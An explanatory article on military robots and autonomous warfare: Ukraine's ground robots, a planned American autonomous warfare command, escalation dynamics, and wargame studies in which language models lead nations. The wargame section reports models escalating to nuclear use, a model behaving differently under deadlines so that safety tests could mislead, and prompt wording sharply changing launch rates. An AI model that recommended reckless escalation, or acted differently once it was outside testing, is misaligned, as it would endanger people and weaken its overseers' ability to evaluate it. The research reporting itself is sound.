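Surrender to machines is well established in this war. Ukraine runs a program that lets Russian soldiers arrange to follow a drone across the lines, and NC13's deputy commander said that at least two prisoners had surrendered to his unit's ground robots. The machine only carries a camera for its operator and shows the prisoner where to walk. Soldiers then search him, treat his wounds and guard him.

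Ground robots can't clear a building or a trench the way an infantry team can, and they struggle with physical obstacles. They also carry limited energy and ammunition, so a machine-gun robot that stops an assault in the morning can be useless by evening unless someone brings it a charged battery and more ammunition.

### Fedorov's Army of Robots

Fedorov wants machines to do much more of this. Zelensky dismissed him in July after Fedorov and General Oleksandr Syrskyi clashed over how Ukraine should fight. According to 24ur, Syrskyi saw drones and robots as a supplement to existing forces, while Fedorov wanted to build the fighting around them. The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* reported that some commanders thought a rapid move to unmanned battle was unrealistic.

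In late September, at a technology conference in Lviv, Fedorov announced the Army of Robots, a private venture meant to invest in companies, develop technology and test it with the military. Its robots would scout, deliver ammunition, evacuate the wounded, handle mines, defend positions and attack. The first should be cheap, humanoid-like machines costing $10,000 to $20,000 each, and Ukraine needs tens of thousands, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*.

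Fedorov's first goal is for a humanoid robot to kill a Russian soldier within six months, by about the end of March 2027. 24 Kanal describes the goal more mildly, as a first confirmed combat result. Few humanoids are available for such a test. UNITED24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine* reports that the American company Foundation Future Industries delivered two of its Phantom robots for evaluation in February 2026. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects to start testing weapons on them "as early as next year". If Fedorov relies on these robots, weapon tests would start at most three months before his deadline.

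Accounts of the twelve-month goal differ:

- The Indian Express describes it as the first successful assault on an enemy position without infantry.
- According to 24 Kanal, a robot is to do the most dangerous part of an assault without infantry.
- Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026) reports the goal as the first operation in which robots and drones coordinate through algorithms.

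In the first version, Fedorov would be promising for September 2027 what Zelensky said Ukraine had already done. The second would be a smaller achievement than the one Zelensky claimed, unless the robot has to be a humanoid. Only the third clearly goes beyond the April claim, because people appear to have driven and coordinated the machines in the assaults so far. It would also be the hardest for outsiders to check, since footage of robots and drones attacking together looks much the same whether software or human operators are coordinating them.

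Critics of such plans object that people must still occupy the ground. Digi24's *După „Armata Dronelor”, Mihailo Fedorov vrea să schimbe fața războiului din Ucraina* says that even after an assault by robots alone, nobody regards territory as taken until soldiers arrive. The narrator of Fedorov's promotional video likewise says that people control the robots from a safe distance and enter a cleared position only when it is safe. Sending robots in before soldiers is a much more modest aim than an army without soldiers. The project's website, however, calls for "full autonomy".

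A first kill by a humanoid robot would show little about whether robots can replace infantry, since an operator could fire a gun mounted on a humanoid much as operators already fire guns on wheeled robots. Fedorov has also suggested that humanoids could reload a machine gun, change a battery or install a sensor. That would matter more, because people still have to go forward to the robots to do these jobs.

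### Pilots and robot wingmen

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, had trained on an enormous number of simulated battles. It then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five to nil in the simulator. But it had advantages that a real aircraft would not have. The simulator gave it the exact position of its opponent, and it took head-on gun shots that Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision.

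The next step was a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. Machine-learning programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA said they did not have to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won. The flights showed that such software can maneuver a real fighter close to another aircraft within safety rules. They did not test a whole mission, in which a pilot also has to identify unknown aircraft, cope with jamming and decide whether to attack.

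The robot wingmen now in development leave much of that to people. The Air Force and Navy call them Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Two Air Force prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025, and both services were still developing such aircraft in autumn 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. A wingman could carry extra missiles or fly ahead into the range of enemy air defenses, so an air force could send more aircraft without more pilots. "Semi-autonomous" here describes how the aircraft flies, not who approves its attacks.

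### An American command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones, robots and AI across the American forces. It would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run operations in a region or for a specific function. The Army, Navy and other services normally recruit and train the people and buy the equipment that these headquarters use. The new command would have some of those powers itself, as US Special Operations Command already does.

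The Pentagon wants the command to start work by 1 October 2027. Until then, an interim effort called Project Agincourt is to bring together troops, engineers and companies and test systems in exercises and, where possible, in combat, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The plan still relies on people, and includes new military job specialties and career paths for those who work with autonomous systems.

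The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which manages drone development, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). That is about 240 times the $226 million the group received the year before. Much of the money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In October, Hegseth said that about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems was part of a $350 billion reconciliation request. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported that the House had passed a resolution offering $60 billion for defense as a whole, mostly for munitions and current wars.

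Congress must approve both the command and the money. A Senate committee backed a similar proposal in its version of the annual defense bill, but the House would have to agree. On 3 December the Pentagon published a memo that calls for choosing a commander for the president to nominate by early January. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the command in the defense bill as shaky and reports that reconciliation appears to have reached a dead end. The Pentagon may therefore be unable to buy what it has requested.

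### The people behind the machines

Ukraine's robots rely on drivers, drone pilots, mechanics who prepare the vehicles in workshops near the front, soldiers who load them, and analysts who study the video. Nobody appears to have published a count of these people. Some 200 Ukrainian companies build ground robots, and the number of military units using them rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, according to *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* (2026). Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion of ground robots, and the ministry reports a continuing need for trained operators.

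Whether robots save labor depends on what they replace. In an invented example, an army has to move one ton of supplies to a position 10 kilometers away. A truck with two soldiers makes the round trip in an hour. A soldier on foot carries 25 kilograms and takes eight hours. A robot carries 250 kilograms and travels for four hours, and each trip requires two more hours of loading, charging and repair in the rear.

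| Method | Trips | Total working hours | Hours soldiers spend on the exposed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Soldiers on foot | 40 | 320 | 320 |
| Robots with one remote driver each | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| Self-driving robots, one supervisor for four | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The remotely driven robots take twelve times as much work as the truck but less than a tenth of the work of soldiers on foot. Robots therefore save lives and labor on roads where attack drones have made trucks unusable, but they would waste labor farther back, where trucks can still drive. Self-driving halves the work in this example, and most of the remaining work is loading, charging and repair. The figures exclude the work of the pilots who watch the route from the air and the workers who build replacements.

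Assaults need many people too. Khartiia's operation used about 50 flying drones. Even if each pilot flew several in turn, the brigade needed pilots, drivers, people to arm and launch the drones, and officers to coordinate them. That may well have been more people than an infantry assault on the same position would have needed, though far fewer of them were in danger.

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, wants robots to replace about a third of the corps's front-line troops by the end of 2026. This is the best-known estimate of how many soldiers robots could replace. Zambian Observer's *Ukraine Moves Toward Robotic Warfare, Aims to Replace One-Third of Frontline Troops* gives the figure as "up to one-third" of infantry, with those who remain becoming a smaller and more elite force. The figure is one commander's goal for a corps that leads in the use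 of ground robots, so it should not be read as a forecast for the whole army. No published count shows how close the corps has come.

Biletskyi also said that infantry now perform just 10 percent of the tasks they did before drones were constantly overhead. If he is right, the number of soldiers an army needs falls much more slowly than the number of tasks they perform. A soldier in a dugout may do little all day, but a robot that brings his water doesn't replace him if his job is to be there when the enemy comes.

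The evidence so far suggests that machines move soldiers to the rear more than they reduce the number an army needs. Ukraine is outnumbered, so when a robot replaces a soldier at the front, that soldier is more likely to fill a gap elsewhere, perhaps as an operator, than to go home. The move can still save the soldier's life, and sparing soldiers unnecessary risk is a strong moral argument for using the machines. They could also let older or injured soldiers do work that used to require fit infantry. The number of soldiers needed would start to fall only if each operator could supervise many machines and the machines needed much less upkeep.

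### What full replacement would take

An army without soldiers at the front would need robots that can climb stairs, step over rubble and search a cellar. The robots would also have to recharge, reload and repair one another under fire, or people would still have to go forward to do it. They would have to keep working without Starlink, using either another link or enough autonomy to operate without one. Factories would have to build far more of them. In May 2026, land warfare researcher Robert Tollast was still expecting the first fight between ground robots, in RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026).

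None of these problems looks impossible to solve in principle. Many officers once doubted that cheap drones would matter, and Ukrainian ground robots went from trials to 31,000 missions a month within a few years. But that growth came mainly from transporting loads, the easiest of the tasks, so it is of little use in predicting how soon a robot will be able to search a house.

People who believe war will always need soldiers on the ground also make an argument that would hold even if machines improved. Armies usually fight for territory because people live there or because a government wants to rule it. After an army takes a town, somebody has to find out who is hiding in the cellars, tell families from enemy patrols, hear complaints, restore the water supply and arrest looters. Machines can help with these tasks, but residents are unlikely to accept orders from a robot unless they believe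 that people with authority back it and can come in person.

This argument applies much less to the belt along the front, where few civilians remain. An army there often needs only to keep the enemy out, and sensors, mines and drones can do much of that without anyone in a trench. For this purpose, Fedorov wants to monitor the battlefield around the clock with cameras and acoustic and seismic sensors. If they work as he hopes, each side could deny the other a strip of land that neither occupies. Armies could plausibly withdraw most of their infantry from the deadliest few kilometers long before they could govern a captured town without soldiers.

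## Would wars fought by machines start more easily or be harder to stop?

If machines let armies withdraw infantry from the deadliest part of the front, fewer soldiers will die. But the fear of losing soldiers makes leaders hesitate to start a war and puts pressure on them to end one. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that leaders would lose that restraint. They also worry that opposing machines could escalate a clash before anyone intervenes, that software could give leaders reckless advice, and that rulers could use machines against their own people.

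### A cheaper decision to attack

A leader who expects no casualties among their own troops faces less opposition at home, and sometimes fewer legal limits. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could keep bombing Libya past a 60-day legal limit without approval from Congress. One of its reasons was that the operation involved no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties.

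In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke describe survey experiments on public opinion in which different groups of Americans read about military operations that used different forces. They report that drones can raise support for an attack compared with ground troops, though the effect was not uniform. This comparison can make drones look more important than they are, because a government without drones might have sent piloted jets, which also put few of its own people at risk. Surveys also measure what voters would accept, not what leaders do.

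Losing few soldiers may also make a campaign easier to continue. American drone strikes in Pakistan began in 2004 and went on for about 14 years. Without drones, the United States might have stopped sooner, or it might have sent troops. But heavy casualties don't always end a war, as Russia's long invasion of Ukraine shows.

The main counterargument is that a country that loses a machine has no deaths to avenge. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and two days later the United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed.

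Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals crisis scenarios in which an enemy had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and they responded with more restraint when it was a drone.

However, an enemy may also shoot at drones more readily. An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit a crewed American plane flying near the Global Hawk but chose not to. The overall danger depends on both effects:

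expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates

Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could increase the overall risk of escalation, even if each shootdown were less likely to escalate, because there could be more shootdowns. As an invented example, suppose two rivals would shoot down two crewed aircraft in a decade, each with a 20 percent chance of leading to wider fighting. The expected number of escalations would be 0.4. If they instead shot down ten drones, each with a 5 percent chance, the expected number would be 0.5.

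People on the ground controlled the drones in these cases, so the evidence covers uncrewed aircraft but not autonomous ones. With an autonomous weapon, a government could also blame an attack on a malfunction, which might give both sides a way to back down if the victim believed the explanation.

### Faster than anyone can intervene

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagine two hostile swarms operating close together. Each side fears that it will lose its swarm if the other fires first, so it lets the software respond at once. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or misread a sudden turn, and open fire. The other swarm fires back, and the exchange may grow before an officer on either side understands what has happened. Nobody can test the two programs together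 beforehand, because neither army will share its software with the other.

Testing one side's software isn't enough to predict whether an exchange of fire between two swarms will escalate. In a simple model, swarm A fires 1.5 shots for every shot it receives and swarm B fires 0.8, so each full round of return fire multiplies the shooting by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If a round takes two seconds, the rate of fire after a minute will be 1.2³⁰, or about 237 times what it was at the start, unless the swarms run out of ammunition. But if B fires only 0.6 shots for every shot it receives, the multiplier is 0.9 and the exchange dies out. A's engineers can't tell from their own program which will happen, because B keeps its ratio secret.

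Machines may also misread signals that people understand. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A human guard would probably know that soldiers shooting into the air want him to turn back. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also raise the hypothetical risk that governments unsure what such weapons can do may look for conflicts in which to test them.

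Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. According to the regulators' report, an investment company's program was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures regardless of price. High-speed trading programs began buying and reselling the contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied.

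A war would lack some of the safeguards that limited the damage from the crash. The exchange could stop every trader at once, and regulators later canceled the most extreme trades, but rival armies have no common authority to stop them, and nobody can undo a missile strike. On the other hand, drones soon run out of ammunition and take seconds or minutes to reach each other, while trading programs can place thousands of orders in that time. The crash is good evidence that separately designed programs can interact in ways nobody intended, but we can't infer from it how likely this is between armies.

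*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organization RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems during a crisis in East Asia. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. This was a single game, and people had to decide how future machines would behave, so it is more useful for finding possible problems than for estimating how common they are.

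Leaders might have a reason to hand over control to machines even if they understand the danger. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

A fight between swarms is not yet a war, and if only machines are lost, leaders may find it easier to stop there than they would after a battle that killed hundreds of sailors. Ships have carried automatic guns since 1980 without starting a war, though those guns mostly defend against incoming missiles rather than patrol next to an enemy's weapons. The risk of war is greatest when leaders believe they can't wait to find out what happened, for example if the clash has disabled radars that warn of a nuclear attack.

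### Language models as national leaders

Software can also influence a war through its advice, and officers already use language models in Maven. Researchers have tested how such models handle a crisis by having them play national leaders.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early test. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional nations for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting situations, with ten runs of each, or 150 simulations in all. They gave each action a score:

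| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Nonviolent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, which began with no attacks, GPT-3.5's average score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none. They made up 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

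The results depend partly on how many points each action scores. Fifteen acts of posturing score as much as one nuclear attack, and a nation that makes one show of force and one peace offer still gains 2 points. Rivera and colleagues also published results using two other scoring methods and called the study a proof of concept.

Payne's games used newer models and lasted longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced its own and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions had hidden values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

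Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. He counts any action worth 450 or more, which includes threats against cities as well as actual strikes, so some of those games may have involved only threats. All-out war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the simulation randomly raised to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

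GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other models, it was usually restrained without a deadline and won none of four games, but it won six of eight with one. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have been misleading about how it would act with one.

The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, however many people would have died. Threatening to destroy cities gained much less territory unless one side had already used a tactical nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. One scenario included the warning, "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." But the rules don't fully explain how the models played, because when GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns.

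The 95 percent figure also counts whole games, and the rate per decision could be much lower. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, with about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 10 percent chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, about 96 percent of games would include a crossing (1 − 0.9³¹).

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of 214 national security experts, who played in teams, with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices agreed considerably with the experts' overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive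 sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was a poor stand-in for a group of people.

### How much a prompt can change

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that develops AI for the American military, tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. An officer who asked once would not know whether asking again would have produced different advice.

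Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the enemy couldn't retaliate. Even when its side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent. Several other models launched almost every time in any language. These results show how much a small change in wording can matter, but because launching was always the winning move, they don't measure how likely a model is to recommend a real strike.

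Some researchers see this sensitivity as a reason for optimism. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

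That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from one model and one scenario. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much less aggressive, other words can probably make it more aggressive, and a leader who wants a war can choose those words. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that armies should test the instructions along with the model.

None of these experiments shows what a military system would advise in a real crisis. Such a system would have different instructions and access to intelligence reports, and officers would more likely ask it for several options than for a decision. A model may also choose bolder moves in an obvious game because they have no real consequences. A person would still decide, although time pressure and automation bias could make them too willing to follow the advice. Stronger evidence would come from trials in which officers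 handle the same crisis with and without the system their army uses.

### Machines that do not refuse

A ruler who wants to crush a protest by force needs many people to obey, and sometimes they don't. In February 1986, crowds in Manila surrounded two military camps where officers had rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines. A marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, received repeated orders to fire on one camp but kept stalling. A helicopter unit that Marcos's commanders expected to attack the rebels landed in the camp and joined them instead. Marcos fled the country the next day.

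Armed machines would carry out such an order unless somebody had programmed them not to. They wouldn't recognize a cousin in the crowd or worry about a later trial.

But soldiers don't reliably refuse orders to kill civilians. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and he went to prison for it. Other units obeyed and killed hundreds of people, possibly many more. A government can make refusal less likely by choosing soldiers from another region or ethnic group, or by punishing those who hesitate. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove a check that has sometimes prevented massacres but has often failed.

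For now, machines need many drivers, mechanics and loaders, any of whom could refuse to work. But these workers are farther from the victims than a soldier with a rifle, and they may not know what their work is for. If technology reduces the number needed, a ruler can choose them more carefully for loyalty, since 20 loyal operators are easier to find than 2,000 loyal soldiers.

The effect on coups depends on who controls the machines. Officers who plan a coup normally have to win over or deceive whole units, but with an automated force they might need only the few people who can command it. If the machines obeyed only the president, generals would find it harder to overthrow him, but he would also be harder for anyone to remove if he refused to leave after losing an election.

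Some evidence suggests that distrust of officers encourages automation. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes an analysis by Georgetown University researchers of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. The researchers suggest that China's leaders want AI partly because they increasingly distrust their senior officers, more than half of whom have lost their posts in a purge since 2022. The researchers are inferring motives, and China also has obvious military reasons to want AI.

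A country could require several institutions, such as the legislature and a court, to approve any use of armed machines within its borders. It could also build the controls so that no single office can activate the machines. These safeguards would work best if the country adopted them before a crisis, because a ruler who already controls the software can remove them.

### Cheap weapons for armed groups

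Hiebert mentions the fear that extremist groups will acquire AI weapons but gives no example. Armed groups do use drones. Islamic State fighters piloted small quadcopters that dropped grenades during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In January 2018, according to Russia's defense ministry, 13 homemade drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, flying to coordinates entered before launch. Neither kind of drone chose its own targets, and there appears to be no public evidence that an armed group has killed anyone with a weapon that does.

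Price is unlikely to keep armed groups from getting autonomous guidance for long. Terminal guidance modules already cost as little as $150, and software is easy to copy. Groups that face jamming would have the same reason as armies to want it. But a group that attacks an undefended market gains little from autonomy, because a pilot can already carry out the attack by remote control.

The spread of such weapons could also make wars between states more likely. Investigators can learn little about who launched a drone that sends no signals and is built from common commercial parts. A government under pressure to retaliate might blame a neighboring state for an attack by a group that the neighbor doesn't control.

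### What rivals could agree on

Rivals can reduce some of these dangers through confidence-building measures, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes as working through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits on weapons. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is one example. If an autonomous patrol boat fired by mistake, its owner could use a hotline to say so before the other side planned a response. But the other government would have to believe the explanation, and the call would take minutes, which is too slow to stop two swarms already shooting.

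Agreed limits on where the machines operate would give people more time to act before the machines meet. If two swarms approach each other at 40 meters a second each, the gap closes at 80 meters a second. They would meet in about a minute if they started 5 kilometers apart, but would take more than ten minutes from 50 kilometers, which is long enough for officers to call each other. Fast missiles would require a much wider gap.

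Rivals could also use radar to check such a limit, but not a limit on software. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with a banned Soviet missile that looked identical to a permitted one. Inspectors could still identify the banned missile by measuring the neutrons it gave off.

Armies could also copy the stock exchange's pause by programming autonomous weapons to stop after a set number of shots until a person lets them continue. In the swarm example, this would end the firing after a few rounds even if only one side did it, as long as the other side fired only in reply. But a real attacker would benefit from the pause, so a ship defending itself against missiles could hardly accept it.

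Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a broader agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021) on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet. Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. A version for machines could set minimum distances and define warning signals that every system must recognize.

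Political conditions for new agreements are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. According to Hiebert, only 35 of the 85 countries at an international summit on military AI in Spain signed its voluntary declaration, and the United States, China and Russia were not among them. But rivals can still agree on rules for avoiding accidents, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972 while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.
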